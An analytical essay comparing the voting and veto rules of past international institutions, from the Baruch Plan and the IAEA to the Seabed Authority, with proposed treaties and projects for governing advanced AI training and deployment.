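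In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch's speech, reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), also called for swift punishment of any state that built a bomb, seized one of the Authority's plants or obstructed its work. The Security Council would decide on the punishment, but no permanent member could veto it.

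Baruch argued that there would be no time to debate, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months. But the American experts who had drafted the technical plan opposed the clause on punishment, according to a 1972 study for a House committee, published by GovInfo. They saw their plan as a warning device that would give other states about a year to respond, and they expected a serious violation to lead to war. On this view, abolishing the veto added little, because a vote to punish the Soviet Union would have meant fighting it whatever the rules allowed.

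The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented an alternative five days after Baruch's speech. It would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, according to an American summary in the archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping the Security Council veto over any system of control.

The two plans put the same concessions in nearly opposite order.

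| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium | States ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks |
| Next | The Authority takes over dangerous activities in stages, and the United States releases the information each stage requires | States agree on a system of control |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | The system of control begins work |
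| State exposed if the process stops halfway | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its uranium deposits while the United States still has bombs | The United States, which has given up its bombs before inspections begin |

The United States had a serious reason for wanting safeguards in place before it gave up its bombs. It had sent most of its troops home, while the Soviet Union kept a large army. Vannevar Bush, a scientist on the committee that oversaw the technical plan, argued that giving up the atomic monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. But the United States never gave a date for disposing of its bombs, and promised to do so only when safeguards gave all states security.

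Under the Commission's reports, the Commission itself would have judged when each stage was complete. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that ten members voted for the plan in December 1946 and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A body with that majority would have decided when the United States had to disarm, so the Soviet Union had reason to distrust the timetable even if it had kept a veto over punishment.

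Moscow was more flexible about inspection than about punishment. It accepted periodic inspections of declared sites, though its proposals largely ignored secret ones. In 1947 it suggested that the control body could make some decisions about inspection by majority vote. The House committee study quotes the historian Bechhoefer, who saw this as an opening to discuss the control body's powers, a less sensitive subject than the veto. The United States did not pursue it. US State Department records show that nine of the Security Council's 11 members supported a resolution endorsing the majority's plan in June 1948, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

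Another voting rule might have made no difference. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center commentary on cables from Stalin's files, the historian David Holloway points out that in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. If so, the veto gave the Soviet Union a convenient public reason to reject a plan it would have refused anyway.

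### The International Atomic Energy Agency: majority votes without a veto

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body that would promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and check that states did not divert its help to weapons. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned before any such agency was created, but later dropped the demand and helped draft the agency's treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with both blocs as members.

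A Board of Governors, now with 35 members, runs the Agency. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them each year. It chooses the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then the most advanced member in each region not represented among those ten. The General Conference, in which every member state sits, elects the other 22. The treaty names no permanent members, but the leading nuclear states can expect the Board to designate them every year.

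Each governor has one vote. Approving the budget requires two thirds of those voting, and most other questions require a simple majority. No state has a veto, even over treaty amendments. Amendments take effect for all members once two thirds of the General Conference approve them and two thirds of the members accept them.

The Soviet Union could accept these rules because joining did not oblige it to open any plant to inspection, and it kept its veto over sanctions. The Agency inspects only where a state has asked for its help or agreed to inspection. If inspectors find a violation, the Board can cut off the Agency's assistance and report the state to the Security Council, but only the Council can order sanctions or force. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto from both the finding of violations and their punishment. The IAEA's rules removed it only from the finding, which a majority of the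 Board can make.

The great powers have lost votes under this arrangement without leaving. In March 2022 the Board deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 26 votes to 2, with only Russia and China against. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China again voting no. Both decisions embarrassed Moscow, but neither could compel it to do anything.

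By 1957 Stalin was dead and the Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons, so the IAEA threatened its security much less than the Baruch Plan had. The Soviet government could also use the IAEA to watch countries such as West Germany. Any of these factors might have led it to join, even under a different voting rule.

### Two rules for opposed groups

Some institutions have to reconcile two groups of states rather than two great powers. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, began in 1991 as a trial programme run largely by the World Bank. Developing countries wanted one vote for each state, while donors wanted votes to reflect their payments. In 1994 they agreed on a double majority. If the GEF's Council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs support from 60 percent of the participating states and from states that have provided 60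 percent of all contributions.

With about 185 participants, any 75 can block a decision. Developing countries can easily do this together, and so can a few large donors whose payments exceed 40 percent of the total. No single donor has come close to that share. In the invented satellite service, the same rule would let Arden pass a decision with any two partners. The other four could overrule Arden only if they all agreed, because together they pay exactly 60 percent.

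The United States, China and Russia all joined the GEF. Its Council almost always acts by consensus, so the voting rule has probably mattered mainly as a guarantee to donors and recipients against what the other group might do. The stakes were also low, because a donor can reduce its next contribution and a recipient can decline a grant. The GEF is therefore a weak test of what rivals would accept on security.

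The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it, but the United States refused to sign. The Reagan administration objected to production limits, to a duty to share mining technology with developing countries, and to a future conference whose amendments could bind states that had not ratified them. A 1994 agreement removed or neutralised all three.

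It also rewrote the voting rules of the Authority's 36-member Council. If the Council cannot agree by consensus, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes cast and must not face opposition from a majority in any of four chambers:

- four large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed;
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining;
- four major exporters of the same minerals;
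- the developing countries among the other 24 members, who sit to represent special interests and the world's regions.

Three states in any of the four-member chambers can therefore stop a decision. The agreement also guarantees a consumers' seat to the country that had the world's largest economy in November 1994, so the United States would keep this seat even if China's economy overtook its own. The largest contributors also sit on a finance committee that works by consensus, so the United States would in practice have a veto over the budget.

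By contrast, the Council must approve a mining application that the Authority's technical commission recommends, unless two thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. A hostile majority therefore could not easily keep American companies out by delaying their applications.

Germany, Japan, Britain, China and Russia all joined in the 1990s. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate, which has never voted on ratification. Approval would require two thirds of the votes. Opponents dislike paying an international body and believe the United States already has the rights it needs. A 1980 American law also lets companies seek mining permits from Washington, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permitting. The negotiators satisfied an American administration but not enough senators for ratification, and they could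 not remove the option of mining without the Authority.

### The Board of Peace: one person's approval

The Board of Peace grew out of a November 2025 Security Council resolution on governing Gaza after the war. China and Russia abstained. Two months later, the Trump administration invited about 60 countries to join a board with a much wider purpose. Its charter, reprinted in Magid's *Full text*, does not mention Gaza and names Donald Trump personally as chairman.

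Each member state has one vote, and every decision needs a majority of those voting and the chairman's approval. The chairman also invites members, approves the agenda and has the final word on what the charter means. The members can overrule him only when he expels a state, and that takes two thirds of them.

A state's membership lasts at most three years unless the chairman renews it. This limit does not apply to a state that pays more than $1 billion in cash in the charter's first year. The payment buys no extra votes, and the chairman can still expel a state that has paid unless at least two thirds of the members object.

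The veto belongs to Trump as chairman, not to the United States. A US official told AFP that a future president could appoint a new American representative, but that Trump could remain chairman until he resigned (Al-Monitor, 2026). He also chooses his successor. Changing the chapters on membership and governance requires a unanimous vote and the chairman's consent. Under the charter's sunset clause, the Board dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year, and only the chairman can renew it. The members therefore cannot let his powers expire while keeping the Board.

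*UN Security Council*, a CIVICUS Lens commentary by an international alliance of campaign groups, lists Belarus, Egypt, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam among those that joined. France and Britain declined. China and Russia did not sign at the launch in January 2026, although Trump had invited President Putin.

The four absent powers all have vetoes in the Security Council, and a new body that took over its work would have reduced the value of those vetoes. Smaller states had no veto to lose and could hope for goodwill in Washington. Fear of being outvoted cannot fully explain the refusals, because the Board can impose very little. Members can leave at once, need not take part in any mission and pay only what they choose. Support from allies is also a poor test, since two of America's closest allies refused while Belarus, an ally of Russia, accepted.

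### What the cases have in common

Rivals' decisions to join are better explained by weighing their power to block against what a majority could order than by the veto alone. The Soviet Union joined the IAEA without a veto, and China and Russia joined the Seabed Authority without one. The Soviet Union accepted majority decisions where the majority could only criticise it, but insisted on a veto where the majority might authorise sanctions or war. Of these cases, the Baruch Plan imposed the heaviest duties and gave members the least protection against the majority.

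A rival also needs a reason to take part. The Board of Peace demanded almost nothing from the other great powers but offered them little. The United States stayed out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it could at best have been a junior shareholder, and kept a leading position in older banks.

Seven institutions are too few to establish a rule, and the cases are not independent. Stalin's government made three of the decisions within about two years, as its relations with Washington worsened. That deterioration alone could explain both refusals, whatever the voting rules. The Soviet bomb programme and the American mining law suggest another explanation, that a state stays out when it can get what it wants alone. The IAEA's success may show only that governments readily join bodies that cannot hurt them.

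The Seabed Authority offers the closest available comparison of membership before and after a change in voting rules. Several industrial countries that had rejected the 1982 terms joined after the 1994 revision. But the negotiators changed the commercial terms together with the voting rules, and hopes of early profits from seabed mining had faded by then, so the countries' decision to join cannot be attributed to the new voting chambers alone.

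A designer can still use the four facts to look for an obvious reason the rival would refuse. It is most useful to write down the worst decision the other members could lawfully make against the rival and ask whether they could enforce it. If they could, the rival will probably demand a veto or a blocking minority it can count on. The designer can grant one, or follow the IAEA and let a majority establish the facts while leaving punishment to another body. The second option makes membership easier to accept, but a state that breaks the rules may then face only a public finding.

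If the parties have to make concessions in stages, the designer should also consider what would happen if the process stopped after each stage. If the same state would be left exposed every time, a better voting rule will not make the bargain acceptable. The parties could instead exchange smaller concessions simultaneously, with each stage judged by someone neither side controls.

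## Testing the voting rules proposed for oversight of advanced AI

By late 2026 governments had set up several worldwide bodies to discuss AI, but none could forbid the training of a dangerous model. Researchers have drafted rules for institutions that would have this power. Some drafts are detailed enough to calculate who could pass or block a decision.

### What the existing bodies can decide

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel is to publish a yearly assessment of research on AI's opportunities and risks. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members from the Secretary-General's list, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* notes that the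 United States asked for a recorded vote. This let the United States put its position on record, but it has one vote and no veto in the Assembly, so it could not stop the appointments alone.

The Dialogue, a forum for governments, first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding rules. A state that dislikes their conclusions can ignore them, so it has little reason to demand a veto.

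China has founded an organisation with a formal voting rule, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Others, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but not the United States or any EU country.

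WAICO's Council decides by consensus where it can. If that fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two thirds of all members must attend. With 37 members, 25 must attend, and 17 of those 25 can pass a decision if everyone present votes. If all 37 vote, any 13 can block a decision. China has no veto. Magliveras puts the minimum for the original 29 signatories at 13 votes, but a quorum of 20 would need 14 if nobody abstained. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so a very small group could start making the organisation's decisions before others join.

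China gives up little by accepting equal votes in WAICO, which covers only civilian AI and mainly handles training, technical cooperation and common standards. Magliveras thinks the Council could adopt binding principles, but a member can leave on a year's notice. SESEC asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. If they do, China's technology and money will probably have mattered more than its single vote.

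### A veto on restrictions and a veto on permission

An institution that controlled AI development would sometimes restrict what developers may do, for example by lowering the limit on the size of a training run, and sometimes permit something that the rules otherwise forbid. A member with a veto could keep an activity legal by blocking a restriction, or keep one from starting by blocking permission.

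Suppose the invented satellite service begins to regulate launches. If launches are legal until the members ban them, Arden can veto a ban and go on launching rockets that scatter debris. If every launch needs the members' approval, Arden can veto the other four states' launches but can't use its veto to get its own approved.

As with unanimity in the EU, each added veto holder makes agreement less likely, so existing rules become harder to change. If five governments can each veto a proposal and each has an independent 80 percent chance of supporting it, it passes 33 percent of the time. The other 67 percent of the time, the existing rule stands, so a risky training method stays legal if the proposal was to ban it, or banned if the proposal was to allow it. Vetoes on permission can also hold up a useful medical system.

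### Two governments that must agree

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt the development of such AI, perhaps for decades. It measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

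| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions that either government can veto |

The upper limit is below what developers had already used by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Under its basic rule, "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members." Each member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who run the system. An individual training run needs permission, so a disagreement prevents it, but a lower limit is a new restriction, so the old limit stays in place if members disagree.

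Under the draft's emergency procedure, the technical body's Director-General can change the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either government can therefore restore the old limits by withholding its vote. The draft leaves unclear whether a member could use its general veto during the thirty days.

Thirty days of algorithmic progress under a fixed computing limit would do little harm. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit becomes about 9 percent looser in a month, but nine times looser in a two-year deadlock. The draft's ban on the research behind this progress should slow it. A sudden discovery is more worrying. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most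 modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A government that had secretly made a similar discovery would also have the most reason to veto a lower limit.

Two governments can stay deadlocked for years, though supporters can say that two can act faster than 190. In a survey that Forethought summarises, people who work in international organisations tended to rate an organisation's ability to solve problems lower if it used consensus rules.

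Consensus also weakens enforcement. The Council must agree to any challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each could also block an official finding that it had broken the agreement. The League of Nations avoided this problem by not counting the votes of the parties to a dispute.

Other provisions in the draft partly offset these vetoes. The technical body must share everything it learns with both governments, which would also use their own intelligence services. Any party with credible evidence of a dangerous project may take "Protective Actions" without asking the Council. These can include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, though the draft treats them as a last resort. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but a member could veto a finding against itself. Scher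 and colleagues argue that an explicit threat strengthens deterrence, but between nuclear powers it could also turn a dispute over evidence into a war.

Other states would have almost no formal power. Amendments proposed by the Executive Council "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council." Other parties can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. They can withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. Those that leave must give up or disable their large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment and remain exposed to Protective Actions, so a threat to leave would give them little leverage.

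The United States and China could admit others to the Council, but this would change the governance structure and so need an amendment that both must accept. A third member would gain a veto over new limits, but the draft gives only American and Chinese inspectors the right to approve individual training runs. Enlargement would therefore make the rules harder to tighten but would not add a check on each run.

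In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Such a Council would violate that principle. Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects where power over AI lies. They expect other states to join once those states understand the danger, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions if necessary. They also argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That is a good argument for some agreement, but it does not justify denying the other parties a vote on amendments.

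### The same ban under majority voting

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same upper limit on training but a 15-member Executive Council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties to the treaty elect the other ten. Each member has one vote and no veto.

A majority can order a challenge inspection or, after seeking consensus for no more than 24 hours, keep an emergency limit in force. An exception to the training ban needs a two-thirds majority. If all 15 members vote, eight can tighten the rules and six can block an exception, which suits a body meant to prevent dangerous steps.

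Two other provisions weaken this protection. A majority can raise the general limit if the Director-General proposes it, so eight votes could allow what nine could not allow as an exception. And when a developer reports a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can ask for more time, whereas under the two-member Council a run cannot start without a response.

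The United States and China would together have two of the Council's 15 votes and could face inspections that both opposed. The Soviet Union accepted majority votes in the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency could not order it to open its plants. Judging by that precedent, the Council would be fairer to other states, but the two states whose consent matters most would be much less likely to accept it.

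### Intelsat for AGI: the votes behind 52 percent

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

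The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. The project would reserve 10 percent for countries in good standing, meaning those that obey its limits on training. It would sell the last 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Votes are allocated by equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders.

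Companies and individuals get no votes, however many shares they buy. The American share of the votes therefore depends on who buys the 23 percent.

| Buyers of the 23 percent | Total votes | American share | Further votes the United States needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries buy 5, companies buy 18 | 82 | 63.4% | 2.7 |
| Companies buy all of it | 77 | 67.5% | None |

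If unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would also start with 52 of 77 votes. It would fall below two thirds of the votes only after other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity on sale.

These figures assume that countries in good standing can vote with their reserved 10 percent. But the proposal gives only members influence over decisions, and many of these countries might not join. If nobody voted with the reserved shares, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 77.6 percent. Other countries would have to buy more than 11 points of those shares before the United States needed their support.

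With 67.5 percent of the votes, the United States would be constrained only by the required number of founders, and would need the support of at least five of the other eight. Of the 512 possible combinations of founders, 93 could pass a major decision. The Banzhaf shares of voting power are 24.9 percent for the United States and 9.4 percent for each other founder.

The draft treaty text in the proposal's appendix leaves out the founders' count. It requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, so with 67.5 percent the United States could make them alone and the other founders would have no power. Major decisions include treaty amendments, so the United States could also rewrite the treaty alone. The omission removes the main limit on American control, though it may be an oversight in a note that its author calls work in progress.

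The original Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed margin of votes beyond the largest member's. Another remedy is to require two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, so that the United States would always need 14.7 percentage points from other countries.

Even the count of founders' votes may be a weak check, because the five English-speaking founders already share intelligence and might often vote together. They would then need support from only one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Those four could block a major decision if they all refused to support it. They matter most for their place in the chip supply chain.

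### Deployment needs allies, training may not

The founders' count gives any four founders a veto on permission to deploy a model. The United States also has a veto. But starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could order one by simple majority, and the others could not vote to stop it. They would have to rely on other safeguards, such as switches that founders could use to shut down the project's data centres.

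This matters because training may itself create the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because otherwise they would also have to control every use of it. MacAskill's project would eventually build superintelligence, and its main protection is that a monopoly would give its members time to slow down. Which voting rule looks safer therefore depends partly on whether one thinks the builders could recognise danger in time.

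The high threshold could also make a released model hard to withdraw. If the members treated a recall as a decision about deployment, the United States or any four founders could keep the model in use.

Members would need the project's approval for any training run outside the project above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. This approval is not on the list of major decisions either, so the American majority could grant it to American companies or refuse it to foreign ones.

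The case for an American majority is that it allows quick decisions and gives the United States a reason to join. Forethought also lists shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. MacAskill concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. He also worries that an international project could be slow and bureaucratic and fall behind competitors.

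The proposal describes its own list of founders as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". MacAskill defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. Britain and the Netherlands have accepted small voting shares in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but a government can more easily accept losing a vote on a loan than losing one on superintelligence.

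### What China would get by joining

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it, but he would encourage China to join later. He also leaves Taiwan out to make this easier. If China bought the whole 23 percent, the United States and the other founders would still have 67 of the 100 votes and could pass any decision without China.

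China would have to give up its largest training runs unless a body with an American majority approved them. In return it would receive profits, some influence and the right to buy advanced chips. Like the Soviet Union under the Baruch Plan, it would have heavy duties and no power to block decisions. A Chinese government that expected to reach AGI itself would have little reason to accept.

The proposal relies on trade to get outsiders to comply. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Others would lose all AI-related trade, a weaker threat to a country that can make its own chips and models. MacAskill accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, but considers a UN-led project less feasible and more exposed to deadlock in the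 Security Council.

Rivals have shared a technical project under weighted votes before. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. Forethought puts the EU's share of the votes at 45 percent and each other member's at about 10 percent. But the budget, new members and treaty changes need unanimity, so China can veto the decisions where it has the most to lose. Fusion research also offers no member a sudden military advantage, which makes unequal votes easier to tolerate.

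### Open Global Investment: control through shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the Open Global Investment model in a 2025 working paper. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and investors around the world could buy shares in them. Foreign shareholders would gain a claim on the profits and some control through company law.

Owning shares in an AI company could give shareholders little control over its models. Companies can issue shares with extra votes, so if the founders owned 10 percent of the shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would have 100 of every 190 votes, or 52.6 percent. Shareholders also seldom vote on products. They elect directors, who appoint the managers who decide whether to train or release a model.

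A foreign shareholder with a small stake would therefore have neither kind of veto. The government of the company's home country would have both, since it could forbid a release or decline to adopt a safety rule that foreign owners wanted. It could also restrict foreign purchases of shares, which limits what the model could offer China.

The model could be set up quickly because companies, share markets and regulators already exist. Wide ownership might also give rivals a reason not to sabotage the project. But votes would depend on wealth, and most people own no shares. The home government might also seize the company once its technology looked decisive, and foreign owners would then depend on that country's courts.

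### Making it easier to stop than to start

The table shows both kinds of blocking power. Its entries for Intelsat for AGI are based on an assumed US vote share of 67.5 percent.

| Proposal | Who can block a new restriction | Who can block a dangerous step |
|---|---|---|
| Two-member Council | The United States or China, at the latest after 30 days | The United States or China |
| Fifteen-member Council, all voting | Any eight members | Any six for an exception to the ban, any eight for a higher general limit |
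| Intelsat for AGI, with the founders' count | The United States, or any four founders on a major decision | The United States or any four founders for deployment, only the United States for training |
| Intelsat for AGI, draft treaty text | The United States | The United States |
| Open Global Investment | The home government for laws, the controlling shareholders for company policy | The home government or the controlling shareholders |

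A designer who mainly fears unsafe AI could set a low voting threshold for stopping AI activities and a high one for starting them. In Intelsat for AGI, any three founders might suspend a training run or a released model for 60 days, and resuming it sooner would require the support of six founders and two thirds of the votes. In the two-member Council, an emergency limit could stay in force until both governments agreed to lift it.

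A leading state would object that a competitor could use such a suspension to catch up. The treaty could reduce this risk by applying each suspension to every developer above a certain size, including those in the country that asked for it. It could also require an independent technical panel to confirm the danger by a fixed date, and end the suspension if the panel disagreed. The leader would still lose more from a general suspension than a state with little to suspend, so it would probably insist on limiting how often any one state could call for one.

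## Writing a declining or time-limited vote for a leading AI state

In Intelsat, the United States agreed to renegotiate its privileges at a time when it expected its lead to shrink. A leading AI state may expect its lead to grow, which makes it harder to choose a trigger, schedule and default for a voting privilege that is supposed to end.

### A date, an event or a measured lead

An end date is hard to set because nobody can know what AI will be able to do by then. A five-year voting privilege agreed in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would be ending now.

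One commercial contract has instead used a capability event as the trigger. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. OpenAI's charter described AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute. A 2023 agreement reportedly used a profit test of about $100 billion instead.

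OpenAI would decide when to declare AGI, and it stood to gain from doing so. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration (OpenAI 2025). Microsoft's rights to research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Six months later the companies removed AGI as a trigger. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence lasts through 2032.

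The companies may have had other commercial reasons for the change, but they ended up preferring dates even though they had lawyers, courts and a shared interest in avoiding a quarrel. Governments that use a capability trigger should at least add a deadline and a certifier that the leader does not choose.

The third possible trigger is the size of the lead. The leader might keep its extra votes for as long as its best model is more than six months ahead of any other state's. But a leader that kept pulling ahead would then never lose those votes, even though the other states would most need them to end in that case. If the rule were reversed, so that the extra votes ended when the lead grew too large, the leader would have a reason to hide its best models. It is therefore safer to use a measured lead to bring forward a fixed end date than to make it the only trigger. Measuring the lead also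 requires inspectors who can see unreleased models.

### What the interim clause leaves open

The rules in MacAskill's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI are explicitly interim. Forethought says that "definitive arrangements" will follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The deadline would therefore be 2035 if AGI arrives in 2030, and 2045 if it arrives in 2042 or never. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived.

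The 2045 date stops the United States from extending the interim rules indefinitely by denying that AGI exists. If AGI came in 2030, denying it could still extend the rules by ten years. The draft does not say who appoints the expert committee, and the appointment is not on its list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose the members with its 52 percent of the vote.

The draft also doesn't say what happens if 2035 passes without agreement. Whether the interim rules continue or the treaty lapses, the United States would lose little by waiting. If the rules continue, as they would have in the original Intelsat, it keeps its majority and can reject every replacement, because amendments need two thirds of the votes. If the treaty lapses, members are free to train large models outside the project, but half of the project's computing capacity would be on American soil,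 and American companies may well have built its models.

A better clause would specify what replaces the expiring vote share. For example, the American share could fall to 30 percent at the deadline, with the difference going to the other members, unless the members had agreed on something else. At a two-thirds threshold, this would end both the American majority and the American veto, whereas a fall to 40 percent would end the majority but leave the veto. The United States might refuse to sign such a clause, but the other states would then learn its intentions before they gave up their own training runs.

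### A step-down with numbers

Suppose a leading state starts with 40 percent of the votes and loses five percentage points every two years until it reaches 20 percent. Decisions need at least 70 percent of the votes.

| Year | Leader's share | Others' share | Veto at a 70 percent threshold | Veto at a 75 percent threshold | Allied votes the leader needs to block at 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
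| 0 | 40% | 60% | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2 | 35% | 65% | Yes | Yes | None |
| 4 | 30% | 70% | No | Yes | Any at all |
| 6 | 25% | 75% | No | No | More than 5% |
| 8 | 20% | 80% | No | No | More than 10% |

The leader loses its veto in year 4, when the other members together hold 70 percent of the votes and can pass a decision without it. If the members raise the threshold to 75 percent before then, as the IMF's members raised theirs while the American share was falling, the veto lasts until year 6. At 85 percent, the leader would keep its veto even with only 20 percent of the votes. A schedule for reducing the leader's votes therefore does little to guarantee that its veto will end unless the treaty also fixes the threshold.

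If the treaty requires "more than" 70 percent, the leader keeps its veto for another two years. The treaty must also specify who receives the released votes. If they all go to a close ally of the leader, the two can still block decisions together.

The leader needs protection too, because from year 4 the others could speed up the schedule without its consent. The treaty could require 85 percent of the vote for any change to the schedule or the threshold, which would let the leader block such changes throughout. This veto would be much less harmful than the American veto over IMF amendments, because the decline is already in the treaty and continues if nobody can agree to change it.

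A single end date would be simpler, but it would cut the leader's share of the votes from 40 to 20 percent at once and give it a strong reason to leave the day before. Reducing the share in steps makes that loss gradual, but the leader still loses its whole veto in year 4. A drafter could soften that by ending the veto one subject at a time, or by replacing it with a power to delay decisions, first for a year, then for six months, then not at all.

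### Five years against a lead of months

The best available figures on the present lead compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) dates an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

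A five-year term is about twenty times as long as a 93-day lead. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind the leading models at release, with no obvious trend. If the gap stayed at three months, a rival would enter the last three months of the term with roughly the capabilities the leader had three months earlier.

Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer one for hacking skills. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that an earlier Kimi model scored 32.2 percent in a test by the British and American governments, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. Public tests may also understate the gap, which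 *How far behind are open models?* found to be four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

None of these figures directly measures one country's lead over another. Ergo is both open and American, and a Chinese laboratory could have a stronger closed model. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Model scores leave out computing power, which determines how many copies of a model and how many experiments a country can run. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Under a treaty that measured only test scores, two states could count as equal even if one had seven times as much computing power as the other.

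### If the leader is stronger when the privilege ends

The main objection to any time limit is that the leader may be far more powerful when the term ends than when it signed. Other states may then be unable to make it keep its promise to give up a veto. AI could increase the leader's power this much because a state with better AI can use it to develop the next generation faster.

The leading state's advantage in capability could grow even if it stayed the same number of days ahead. At the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, three months of progress amounts to a factor of about 1.3. Forethought also considers a scenario in which political leaders take seriously a 100,000-fold gain in one year. At that rate, three months amounts to a factor of about 18.

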